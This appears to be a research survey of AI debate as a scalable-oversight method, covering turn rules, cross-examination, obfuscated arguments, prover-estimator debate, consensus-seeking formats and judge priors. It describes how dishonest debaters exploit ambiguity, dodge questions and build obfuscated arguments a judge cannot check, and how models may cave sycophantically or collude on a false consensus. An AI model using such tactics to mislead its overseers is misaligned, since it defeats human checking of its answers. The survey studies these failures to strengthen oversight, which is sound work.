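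A commenter objected that the format isn't adversarial debate, because the critic may agree with the proposer, and called it a grader with extra steps. The researchers accepted that it is collaborative. They also limit their conclusion to judging finished answers, since rebuttals could still be useful in training. A critic trained to win has more freedom to invent objections when nobody will reply. Michael and colleagues also found that a quarter of people's mistaken debate verdicts came after a single round, which is another reason for caution. For human judges, an opening statement and one reply from each side is a reasonable default, with further rounds only if the judge asks for them.

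### Who speaks first, and for how long

Much of what researchers know about turn rules comes from debates between people that a team at OpenAI ran in 2019. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues say they wanted a format in which judges would pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, confusing problems. One problem is whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

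The team found that a debater could gain an advantage by setting the terms of the discussion. A dishonest debater would break the problem down in a misleading way and then make claims that were true within that framework. The honest side tended to do worse if it spent its turns attacking this case instead of building its own. The team also worried that speaking first or last might be an advantage, so they had both debaters write at the same time, first building their own cases and then attacking each other's.

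With simultaneous turns, a debater can't answer a point until the following round. Alternating turns allow direct answers but leave the last speaker unanswered. Michael and colleagues combined the two, with simultaneous openings followed by alternating replies. A designer who alternates turns can bar new evidence from the final turn, and should randomize which side speaks last so that the order doesn't favour the right answer. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a forum post, proposes borrowing from American policy debate, which has separate speeches for building a case and for rebutting one, but it offers no experimental evidence.

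Turn length involves a similar trade-off. Short turns save the judge's time and stop debaters from burying the opponent in claims. But OpenAI's debaters had only 250 characters for a whole argument, and Barnes and colleagues found it very hard to refer precisely to an unfamiliar concept in so little space. One remedy is to let debaters number a piece of text once and then cite that number, with software ensuring that it always refers to the same words. Michael and colleagues later allowed 750 characters per turn, and Khan and colleagues allowed 150 words. Both limits are safer starting points. Nobody has compared different limits with human judges while holding everything else fixed.

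### Questions from the judge

Letting judges ask questions cleared up confusion in Irving and Askell's informal debates, but larger tests have not found a benefit. Judges' questions made no difference to accuracy in Khan and colleagues' debates with human judges, and a preliminary test for *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found no significant effect with a model judge.

The OpenAI experiments suggest a reason. Early on, the team let smart, motivated judges interact with the debaters for about an hour, but the debates still did not work reliably. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or answered with questions of their own. In one exchange, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest side asked what "varying" meant, then demanded an explanation of something else.

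Judges may also ask the wrong questions. AISI lists as open problems whether questioning a strong model helps people tell if its answers are accurate, and which questions work best. Until these are resolved, a designer can leave out judges' questions about the argument without much risk, and can then show one transcript to many judges. For questions about what the problem itself means, however, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes using a separate person who could not see the debate, so that debaters would not waste turns arguing over definitions.

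### How ambiguous wording wins debates

The OpenAI team structured the debates to stop evasion. Each debater supported its answer with two to four short claims, and the opponent raised objections. The debater could concede or challenge each objection. One challenged objection became the topic of the next round, and this repeated until the dispute was small enough for the judge to settle. Whoever won the last round won the debate.

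Dishonest debaters then began to win through ambiguity. Barnes and colleagues describe a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, floating in a tub. The dishonest side argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sits deeper and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill, because the air no longer displaces any. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make water spill, but its displacement doesn't increase.

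No single meaning makes the whole argument work. But the structured format examined one step at a time, so the dishonest debater could choose a meaning after seeing which step the opponent attacked. Explaining the switch took up the honest debater's space and often failed to convince the judge. The judge couldn't simply punish ambiguity, since honest debaters also write ambiguous sentences when limited to 250 characters.

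### Cross-examining an earlier copy

Barnes and colleagues proposed cross-examination as the solution. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater. Later, the opponent can ask the copy what it meant, in up to 200 characters, and show the answer to the judge. The copy was saved before the opponent attacked a particular step, so it can't tailor its answer to that attack.

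In the iceberg debate, the honest side asks the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copy says no, the honest side attacks the inference that the water spills. If it says yes, the honest side attacks the claim that displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the honest side shows the judge the contradiction. A copy that refuses to answer is harder to handle, but the honest side can rephrase the question and eventually quote the refusals as evidence of evasion.

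Cross-examination also makes debate more powerful in theory. With perfect debaters, it expands the class of problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. The practical evidence is much weaker. Barnes and colleagues write that cross-examination seemed to help in several examples, but they don't report accuracy with and without it.

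They also had doubts about training AI systems this way. A debater would benefit if its copies agreed with one another but were unpredictable to the opponent, which may be a copy of the same model. They suspected this game has no stable solution. Their rules also let the questioner ask the same question about ten times and show the judge only one answer of its choice. This could be unfair to an honest AI debater, since language models sometimes answer the same question differently by chance. Showing the judge every answer would reduce the problem.

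### Why people cannot fully reproduce it

Nobody can save a copy of a person's mind, so experiments with human debaters need a substitute. Barnes and colleagues suggest two, one of which is backtracking. When a debater's answer surprises the opponent, both return to the original statement, the debater commits to a meaning, and they replay the debate from there. This depends on good faith, because a losing debater could keep sending the debate back.

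The other substitute uses teams of two. One member of each team debates while the partner waits outside. If a debater seems to have changed its story, its partner comes in, reads the debate only up to the disputed statement, along with any private notes, and answers the same question. The opposing team's partner then sees both answers and tries to guess which one came from the debater's partner. A correct guess wins the debate. The researchers had not tested this version when they published it, and a commenter pointed out that blind guessing succeeds half the time, so any team that expects to lose should call for the test at once.

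AISI has asked researchers to test whether the benefit of cross-examination can be replicated in human experiments. It notes that more recent experiments with people, such as Michael and colleagues', have not used cross-examination. It adds that a replication needs careful design because people's mental states can't be fully copied.

The difficulty applies only to human debaters. With AI debaters, researchers can recreate the earlier debater by running the same model on the transcript up to the disputed statement. They could then compare the same format with and without cross-examination to find out whether human judges understand and use the contradictions it exposes. The experiment would require dishonest models skilled enough to exploit ambiguity.

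### Errors that nobody can find

Cross-examination helps an honest debater who knows where the error is. In later OpenAI debates, the honest side often didn't know. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 100 steps, all of them necessary, and one step is wrong. A judge who can check five steps at random has a 5% chance of finding the error, and would have to check 50 to have an even chance.

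Debate is supposed to do better than random checking because the honest debater can keep picking the half that contains the error, as in the prime-counting example. Seven rounds are enough to narrow 100 steps to one. But an honest debater who has to guess which half to pick each time will reach the error only about 1% of the time. This happens in what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, where both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the mistake.

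Barnes ran into the problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that water would squirt farther from one pipe. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't say where. Under the rules, an argument stood if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

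Barnes and Christiano also describe a method for building such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a relevant claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true anyway. It then argues that the claim is true and that the claim supports the answer, and defends both points in the same way. After many repetitions, the error could be almost anywhere. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build one for every physics question they were studying, but they had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws.

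A judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano mapped two honest arguments about the physics questions, and the maps reached 20 to 30 claims well before they were complete. A dishonest opponent can say that a long honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere, which is also what an honest debater says about an obfuscated argument. The honest debater may have good reasons for suspicion, such as long experience of which approaches to a problem go wrong, but be unable to explain them to a layperson.

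Long arguments are dangerous when a single error can invalidate them. If an argument instead fails only when at least 50 of its 100 steps are wrong, five random checks will expose a false conclusion about 97% of the time.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, use this difference to design a protocol in which the honest side doesn't need to find the error. One debater, the prover, makes the argument. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true. It works as follows for a yes-or-no question:

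1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns more if the estimator agrees with its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. Software works out what these imply about the original claim and compares the result with the estimator's earlier probability. If the prover predicted the direction of the gap, it gains in proportion to the gap. If it predicted the wrong direction, it loses in the same proportion. The estimator's gains and losses are the reverse.
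5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and they repeat the process with higher stakes.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last small claim directly, and the prover wins or loses according to how far the estimator's probability was from that judgment.

Suppose the prover divides the 100-step argument into four groups of 25, and neither side knows which group contains the error. The estimator can give each group a 75% chance of being sound. To gain points, the prover has to pick a group and claim that the estimate is too high or too low. If it picks at random and claims "too low", it has a 75% chance of gaining 25 points and a 25% chance of picking the flawed group and losing 75. Its average gain is zero, so it no longer benefits from hiding the error.

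An honest prover can still win. If the estimator assigns a low probability to a true claim, that estimate must conflict with either its own estimate in a later round or the person's judgment at the end. The prover has the right answers, so it can predict which way the estimate is wrong. The stakes rise each round so that the prover's final gain is larger than all its earlier losses.

The guarantee for honest provers depends on an assumption called stability. It means that if each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρ* × *ε* of being wrong, for some modest number *ρ*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. Suppose 400 of 600 studies do. About 100 of those 400, or a quarter, would have to be flawed to remove the majority, so *ρ* is 4. In the argument with 100 necessary steps, a 1% chance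 of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong, so *ρ* is 100.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. This protects people from obfuscated arguments but also excludes some sound reasoning, such as long mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling those separately, with proofs that a computer can check. Low stability also increases the number of debates needed for a useful training signal. That number grows roughly as *ρ* raised to the power of the number of rounds, so five rounds take about a thousand debates if *ρ* is 4 and ten billion if it is 100.

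The computation the estimator needs also rises steeply with the number of subclaims, so each split has to produce only a few. The proof concerns average rewards and does not guarantee a correct verdict in every debate. The theory assumes the final human judgment is correct, so a person's systematic mistakes remain a problem. Three of the researchers found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

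### Has anyone tried it with people?

No published test of prover-estimator debate with people appears to exist. AISI has asked for one, describing the protocol as not yet empirically tested.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried prover-estimator debate with small language models, training Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on QuALITY questions. Stronger models stood in for the human judge. Neither the prover nor the estimator learned its role. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed at about 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

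Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models learn in training. Their experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the models' limited ability, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the protocol, but it shows that splitting a claim sensibly and estimating probabilities, two skills the theory assumes, are hard.

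People might be better at both, and a human trial would not have to train anyone from scratch. Two experts could play the prover and the estimator, using the physics questions where the OpenAI format failed, with a layperson judging the final claim. AISI also asks for experiments on stability, in which researchers slightly change a protocol's inputs and measure how much the outcome changes. Those experiments could come first, since the protocol is useful only for subjects where people can build arguments that hold despite a few mistakes.

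## Asking debaters to seek agreement

In most of the formats described so far, two sides compete and a judge chooses between them. Under consensus framing, the two sides look for the right answer together and either may change position, so the judge may receive one agreed answer instead of two opposing cases. Jiang and colleagues tested a version they call Disagreement Resolution. It led model judges to the right answer more often than debate did, largely because the two models agreed on an answer and the judge accepted it.

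### Mediation and the double crux

The idea comes from mediation. A mediator helps two parties settle a dispute themselves, rather than ruling on it as a judge would. The mediator looks for the point they really disagree on, gets each to acknowledge what is sound in the other's case, and narrows the dispute step by step. Jiang and colleagues want two AI systems to resolve their disagreements this way, with a weaker judge checking the outcome.

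The analogy with mediation is imperfect. Mediation between two neighbours succeeds if they agree on the height of a hedge, whatever height they choose, but a factual question has a right answer regardless of what anyone agrees. Agreement between two AI systems is therefore useful only if they usually agree on the right answer.

Jiang and colleagues also draw on the double crux technique, which the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches at its workshops on reasoning. Suppose one person thinks middle-school students should wear uniforms and another thinks they shouldn't. They look for a second statement that they also disagree about and that both their views depend on. The statement might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. If the supporter would give up on uniforms after learning that this is false, and the opponent would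 accept them after learning that it is true, they have found a double crux. Ideally, the crux is more concrete than the original question, so that evidence can settle it. If it isn't, they look for another crux that their disagreement about the first one depends on.

CFAR argues that this saves effort. In an ordinary argument, people hide what their views depend on so that opponents can't attack it, and they guess at what the other side's views depend on. Since people know their own reasons best, both sides learn faster if each states its own. The technique requires good faith and a willingness to be wrong, which a debater rewarded only for winning would lack. Sabien's *Double Crux*, a handbook version of the original essay, gives its status as "Preliminary/tentative".

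Language models may also lack the self-knowledge that the technique relies on. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) had models write several forecasts of the same event, such as a basketball game, then compared the forecasts in pairs to find the cruxes, the factual questions on which they differed. It also asked a model to predict the cruxes in advance. The predicted cruxes overlapped with the real ones less than they would have if the two lists had been shuffled together at random. For the basketball games, the model had read every report that the forecasts drew on, so missing information doesn't explain the failure there.

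Asking debaters to name the crux before they argue is therefore unlikely to work. It is safer to look for the crux in arguments they have already written, as Disagreement Resolution does.

### How Disagreement Resolution works

The protocol has six steps:

1. Two models answer a multiple-choice question separately and give their reasons. The process continues only if their answers differ.
2. Each model reads the other's latest answer and reasoning. It lists every specific conflict between them, such as a different number or an unstated assumption, and says who has the stronger argument on each. These disputed points are the cruxes.
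3. Each model updates its belief about which answer is right and states its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. Each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes out its reasoning again.
5. If the answers now match, the discussion stops. Otherwise, the models repeat steps 2 to 4, up to a limit of five turns.
6. The judge reads the final answers and reasoning and gives a verdict. The judge knows whether the models agree, and may reject an answer they share.

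One published example is a puzzle in which the player must combine 3, 3, 7 and 7 to make 24, using each number exactly once. The task is to pick the correct intermediate result from several numbers. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, which is right because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6 and relied on 3 × 7 + 3 = 24, which leaves out a 7.

The models revise their answers at the same time, so when each persuaded the other on the first turn, they swapped answers. On the second turn they swapped back. On the third, GPT-4o adopted 3/7 and Claude kept it, pointing out that the other solution used only three of the four numbers. Finding this crux settled the question correctly. But the models came close to agreeing on the wrong answer, 6. The discussion would have ended there if GPT-4o had kept its answer on the first turn, when Claude switched to it.

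An exchange can end in three ways. Both models may settle on the right answer, which Jiang and colleagues call truth consensus, or on the wrong one, which is an agreement trap. Or they may still disagree after the last turn, as they always do in a debate with fixed positions, and the judge has to choose between them.

### What the experiment found

Jiang and colleagues took difficult multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks. GPQA covers graduate-level science, SuperGPQA covers 285 academic disciplines, and Humanity's Last Exam is meant to test the limits of AI systems' knowledge. They kept 620 questions on which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 disagreed on 367 of these, and two open models, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, disagreed on the other 253.

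The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In the debate condition, each debater defended its first answer for five rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. In double consultancy, each consultant argued for its answer over five turns without seeing the other's arguments.

The table gives judge accuracy, averaged over the three benchmarks and both judges. The last row shows the score from always accepting the answer of the stronger model in each pair.

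| | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always following the stronger model | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of benchmark, judge and debater pair, and eight of those differences were statistically significant. Most of the advantage came from the pair of GLM and Kimi. When the pair was GPT-4o and Claude, the judges did slightly better with double consultancy.

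Debate was a weak baseline here because it did no better than the 50% a judge would have scored by guessing between the two answers, one of which was always right. It might do better with human judges, since Carro and colleagues found that debate improved the judgments of laypeople but not those of most weaker models.

Disagreement Resolution also differed from debate in several rules at once. The models could switch answers and had to list their conflicts, and the judge read a few final steps of reasoning instead of ten speeches. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain came from asking the models to cooperate.

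The advantage depended on the judge. For GPT-4o and Claude, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the judges on each benchmark by their accuracy without help. Disagreement Resolution was 6.3 points ahead of debate on average with the weakest judge, but debate was ahead by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger judges. They suggest that a stronger judge can learn from the conflict in a debate, while a weak one cannot follow it.

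### When agreement beats debate

A short formula shows why the judge's ability matters so differently in the two formats. Let *T* be the share of exchanges that end in true agreement, *F* the share that end in false agreement, and *D* the share that end in disagreement. Let *q* be the chance that the judge picks the right answer when the models disagree. If the judge always accepts an agreed answer, then

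judge accuracy = *T* + *q* × *D*.

The judge accepts any answer the debaters agree on, so agreement on a wrong answer adds nothing to accuracy. Suppose 62% of exchanges end in agreement on the right answer, 34% in agreement on a wrong one, and 4% in disagreement, which the judge settles by tossing a coin. Accuracy is then 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 64%.

In a debate, the models always disagree, so accuracy is simply *q*. Debate is better when *q* is greater than *T* + *q* × *D*, which rearranges to

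*q* > *T* ÷ (*T* + *F*).

The right-hand side is the share of agreements that are correct. In the example it is 0.62 ÷ 0.96, or about 64.6%. (It matches the score for following the stronger model only by coincidence.) A designer should therefore choose debate if judges pick the right side of a debate more often than the models' agreements are correct. This assumes that judges find the remaining disagreements as easy as ordinary debates. They are probably harder, but there are so few of them that the error is small.

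The formula also shows that once the models usually agree, training the judges or using experts as judges instead of weak models would barely improve accuracy. Raising *q* from 50% to 90% would raise the accuracy of debate by 40 points, but in the example it would raise the accuracy of Disagreement Resolution only from 64% to 65.6%.

Human judges scored above the 64.6% threshold in the two hidden-passage experiments, with 84% and 88% accuracy, but below it in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, with 57.6%. We can't tell from these figures which format would do better in either case, because the share of correct agreements would also vary. For example, two models that have both read a story would probably agree on the right answer far more than 64.6% of the time.

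### Did judging become easier?

Jiang and colleagues describe the judge's new role as verifying a consensus, which should be easier than deciding between two sophisticated arguments. In their experiments, however, the judge seems to have verified very little. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the models reached agreement in 607 of 619 completed exchanges, and the judge accepted all but two of the agreed answers. The published accuracy figures imply that at least 215 of the accepted answers were wrong.

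Jiang and colleagues write in their lay summary for the conference that models that can't agree make their remaining disagreement easier for the judge to check. Only 12 exchanges with this judge ended in disagreement, too few to test the claim.

The instructions may have encouraged the judge to defer. The prompt included a statement that the models agreed and an instruction to rely on logical coherence instead of subject knowledge. Two models that have revised a wrong answer together can easily give a coherent argument for it. The prompt also had no separate place for the conflicts the models had listed, so the judge might not have known what they had disagreed about.

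Always following the stronger model would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than Disagreement Resolution. Claude and Kimi were each more accurate than their partner on all three benchmarks, so a user could have learned which model to trust from a small set of questions with known answers.

The discussions did help on GPQA, where judges scored between 5.6 and 11.8 points more with Disagreement Resolution than they would have by following the stronger model. Jiang and colleagues also removed questions at random until each model in a pair was initially right about half the time, so that following either one would score about 50%. On this balanced set, the published results average about 59% for Disagreement Resolution and 42% for debate across all 12 combinations. This is the best evidence that the models were moving towards the right answer instead of deferring to the stronger partner.

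On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, judges were less accurate when the models discussed their answers. On the questions where Claude and GPT-4o disagreed, Claude began with the right answer 63.6% of the time, but the judges scored only about 38% after the discussion, compared with about 57% when they read separate arguments from the same two models. GPT-4o switched answers in 86% of its moves, so the outcome depended largely on whether Claude kept its answer, and Claude often gave up a correct one on these hard questions.

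You can't tell which agreements to trust from the debaters' stated confidence. Jiang and colleagues converted "high", "medium" and "low" into probabilities of 75%, 50% and 25% and calculated Brier scores. They report good scores of around 0.1 when a model kept or adopted the right answer, and poor scores of around 0.5 when it kept or adopted the wrong one. A model that always claimed high confidence would show a similar pattern. When weighted by how often each kind of move occurred, the four models' overall scores are between 0.24 and 0.27, about what a model would get by always stating 50%.

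This also limits their theoretical guarantee. They prove that Disagreement Resolution is at least as accurate as debate if the judge is weak enough and the models are well calibrated. In the proof, the share of true agreements is at least 1 − 8*β*, where *β* is the Brier score of the worse-calibrated model. This bound is positive only if *β* is below 0.125, so it guarantees nothing for models with scores like these.

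Other groups of models also lose correct answers in discussion. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had teams of four models discuss benchmark questions for four rounds and then vote. The teams did between 6.3% and 41.1% worse than their best member. Telling them which member was the expert did not fix this, because they tended to compromise between expert and non-expert views. Teams of people usually match their expert once they know who it is. Compromise can turn a right answer into a wrong one on a factual question, though it may be a good outcome in mediation.

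A format in which the judge accepts nearly every agreed answer leaves the models to check themselves, which defeats the purpose of oversight.

### Dishonest models

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are competent and generally follow the instruction to cooperate. They answer the objection that a model might be fundamentally dishonest by saying that debate and Disagreement Resolution are "similarly vulnerable" in that case.

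That is doubtful when only one of the models is dishonest. In a debate, the honest model keeps its position to the end, so the judge always hears the case for the right answer. In Disagreement Resolution, the dishonest model only has to talk its partner out of the right answer. The discussion then stops, and the judge receives two explanations of why the wrong answer is correct and no objection to either. A dishonest model is unlikely to fool a strong partner but not the judge. However, the partner may also give in without being fooled, because it tends to agree.

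Models do tend to agree too readily, a habit researchers call sycophancy. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) found a strong correlation (0.90) between how readily models agreed without giving a substantive reason and how often they abandoned correct answers during a disagreement. Telling models to care about the truth may not be enough to stop this. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), Wynn, Satija and Hadfield instructed models to maximise a score based on the correctness of their answers, and the models still switched from right answers to wrong ones about as often. When Jiang and colleagues told one model to resist agreement or to seek it, accuracy on the 126 GPQA questions stayed between 66.7% and 68.3% whatever the instruction.

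Some evidence suggests that a tendency to compromise can also help. When Pappu and colleagues told one member of each team to sabotage the result, the team's performance barely fell, because compromise diluted the saboteur's influence as well as the expert's knowledge. But those teams had four members and took a majority vote, so the result may not hold for a pair, where the saboteur faces only one other model.

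If both models are dishonest, they can agree on a false answer. Competitive debate offers some protection because each side gains by exposing the other, although copies of the same model might cooperate anyway. Asking the models to seek agreement removes their incentive to expose each other. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that people may rely too much on a false consensus and call for safeguards against collusion.

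### Shared errors

Honest models can also agree on a wrong answer because they have learned the same mistake. Suppose two models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If they always make the same errors, an agreed answer is right only 80% of the time, the same as an answer from one model alone.

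*TRACE* (2026), a paper on making AI reasoning auditable, warns that even models from different companies learn from overlapping data, so their agreement should carry little weight unless new, checked evidence supports it. Agreement reached through discussion is even weaker evidence, because each model has seen the other's answer. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) studied discussions among copies of similar models and found that they reasoned better when each corrected its own work alone.

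Jiang and colleagues kept only questions on which one model started with the right answer, so their experiment could not detect shared errors. In practice, two models will sometimes start with the same wrong answer, and Disagreement Resolution then has nothing to resolve. A debate with assigned sides would still show the judge a second answer.

Designers also have to distinguish agreeing on an answer from sounding agreeable. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had models discuss 50 questions about political and social opinions. When told to seek common ground, the models reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the models. When told to stress-test each other's positions, they did so in only 10% to 19%. Each discussion mixed both instructions, and more than 92% of the time the models ended with the option they had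 started with. These questions had no right answers, so the models had less reason to change their minds than they would on a question of fact. But a transcript full of concessions could still convince a judge that the two sides had resolved a disagreement when neither had changed its answer. Disagreement Resolution avoids this problem by comparing the chosen answers and ignoring how much agreement the models express.

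### Cooperating without having to agree

Debaters can cooperate and still leave the decision to the judge. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with competitive debate and with discussion aimed at consensus. The task was to decide whether each of 420 responses written by GPT-4 contained an error, and the study used six combinations of debating models.

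In their collaborative format, two models defend opposing answers, but both are instructed to help the judge find the truth. Each proposes two to four decisive checks, such as whether the response breaks a stated requirement, and applies them to both sides. It supports its claims with verified quotations, states the opponent's strongest correct point, admits one way its own argument could fail, and gives its confidence. A model judge then decides.

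The numbers below are F2 scores, averaged across the six combinations. F2 is like F1 but gives more weight to catching errors than to avoiding false alarms.

| Method | Average F2 score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Competitive debate | 52.7 |
| Discussion aimed at consensus | 80.8 |
| Stronger model alone | 82.0 |
| Collaborative format | 83.4 |
| Calling every response wrong | About 89 |

The last row is calculated from the paper's data and does not appear in the paper itself. About 62% of the responses contained errors, so a judge that called every response wrong would catch every error and be right 62% of the time, for a score of about 89. The comparison therefore shows that competitive debate made judges miss many errors, but judges in the collaborative format could have scored well just by reporting errors more readily, without being good at telling faulty responses from sound ones.

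The transcripts are more informative. A separate model rated the claims each side made about the responses on which the two models disagreed. The collaborative format had the largest share of supported claims, and competitive debate had the largest share of contradicted ones. Competitive debaters invented evidence and sounded overconfident, while models seeking consensus repeated each other. When a strong model and a weaker one sought consensus, the strong one often gave up a correct judgment, and the answer they settled on had little to do with which one was right.

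Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that the collaborative format is best. One part of their argument is that if discussion removes the points on which the models disagree, an ideal judge can only lose information. Human judges are not ideal, however, and might do better with less to read. The rest of the argument is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that competing debaters settle into the pattern of play that is worst for the judge and that cooperating debaters settle into the best, which almost guarantees that cooperation comes out ahead.

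The choice of models also mattered. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini using the collaborative format, with a third copy as the judge, scored about 81, while one copy working alone scored 82. Different models tend to make different mistakes. Across the pairs that Chen and colleagues examined, always picking the model that was right would have removed 18% to 77% of the better model's errors. Designers who use any cooperative format should therefore pair models from different developers.

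### Agreeing on the facts, then arguing about the crux

A designer could combine the two approaches by having debaters cooperate until they find the crux of their disagreement and then compete over it. The collaborative format above is the closest design tested, but it mixes cooperation and argument in every turn. There appears to be no published test of a format with separate stages, with either people or models as judges.

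Take the earlier dispute about whether a factory leak killed the fish in a river. The debate could run as follows:

1. Each debater writes an answer and the argument for it, without seeing the other's.
2. Each marks the other's claims as accepted or disputed. Software turns the accepted claims into a list of agreed facts, such as that the factory leaked solvent on 3 June and that about 2,000 fish died on 5 June.
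3. From the disputed claims, the debaters look for one that would change both their answers. Here it might be whether fish also died upstream of the leak.
4. They argue about the crux from fixed positions, using verified quotations or other evidence that the judge can check.
5. The judge decides the crux, and then whether it settles the original question.

This would shorten the debate and spare the judge from working out what the dispute is about. Unlike Disagreement Resolution, it also guarantees that the judge hears both sides of the point that matters most.

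A dishonest debater could still exploit the early stages. It could get an ambiguous claim onto the list of agreed facts and later rely on a different meaning, as dishonest debaters did in the OpenAI experiments. Cross-examination before the list is final would make that harder. The dishonest side could also refuse any crux it would lose on. If the debaters can't agree on a crux, each could choose one, and the judge could hear a short debate on both. Some questions have no single crux. CFAR describes cases in which a person has eight reasons for a belief, any five of which would be enough. In those cases, the debaters would have to argue about the strongest few.

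Another option is to add a dissenter to Disagreement Resolution. When the models agree, a third model argues for the answer they dropped, and the judge sees both cases along with the models' original answers. This would give the judge a chance to notice an agreement trap, but the third model would also argue against correct agreements. The design is worth using only if it leads judges to reject more false agreements than correct ones. Nobody appears to have tested it either.

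A safeguard that takes less work is to compare the models' reasons as well as their answers. Reber and colleagues point out that two forecasts can reach the same conclusion from conflicting claims about the facts. If two models give the same answer for incompatible reasons, at least one has made a mistake, and the judge should examine the conflict before accepting the answer.

The experiments by Jiang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues used no human judges, so a human trial should come before any of these refinements. It could compare debate, Disagreement Resolution and the staged format on the same questions. Detecting a difference as large as the one between 49.2% and 62.1% would take about 230 independent judgments per format. Researchers could also show half the judges one final argument without saying that both models endorse it. If those judges rejected more of the wrong answers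 than the others did, the announcement of agreement would be discouraging people from checking, and a designer could leave it out.

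## Choosing judges and combining their verdicts

Judges usually come to a debate with an opinion. They may have distrusted vaccines for years, or just have a hunch about which answer sounds right, and either can decide their verdict before the debate begins. A designer therefore has to decide whom to recruit and how to allow for what they already believe. Combining several judges' verdicts protects against one person's mistakes, but not against mistakes they all share.

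### How a prior belief can look like an effect of the format

Suppose two groups of judges test two debate formats, and neither format changes anybody's mind. If 70% of the first group and 60% of the second believed the right answer before the debate, the first format will appear ten points better. Random assignment reduces such differences but doesn't remove them. With 90 judges per group and a two-choice question they know little about, the groups' starting accuracy will differ by seven points or more in about a third of experiments.

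Asking each judge for an answer before the debate makes the problem visible. Let *s* be the share of judges who are right at the start, *k* the share of those who keep their right answer, and *c* the share of the others who switch to it. Then

final accuracy = *s* × *k* + (1 − *s*) × *c*.

The format can affect only *k* and *c*, so researchers should report both. Two formats with the same final accuracy may differ in how often they correct people who are wrong and how often they keep people who are right from changing their answer.

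Judges should also state their confidence, because someone who is 55% sure will probably change their mind more easily than someone who is 95% sure. A designer can check whether answering before the debate makes judges slower to change their minds by asking only half of them for an initial answer and comparing the two halves' final accuracy.

### Judges with strong opinions

Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people online to find equal numbers of judges with mainstream and sceptical views on COVID-19. In each session, a judge first rated a claim true or false and gave a confidence level from 0 to 100. Three rounds followed with either two AI debaters or one AI consultant assigned a side at random. The judge could ask questions during the rounds in both formats, then gave a final verdict. Each format had 448 sessions, which lasted about 11 minutes on average.

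Judges' general views poorly predicted whether they were right about a particular claim. Before the debates, judges with mainstream views were right 64.2% of the time and sceptics 62.0%. Someone can believe that masks work and still misjudge a claim about how well homemade cloth masks compare with surgical ones. Recruiting judges from both camps therefore doesn't tell a designer what they believe about the specific question being debated.

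The first answers also explain why debate's advantage over consultancy was so much smaller among sceptics. Debate raised each group's accuracy by about seven points, but consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% and raised sceptics' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3%.

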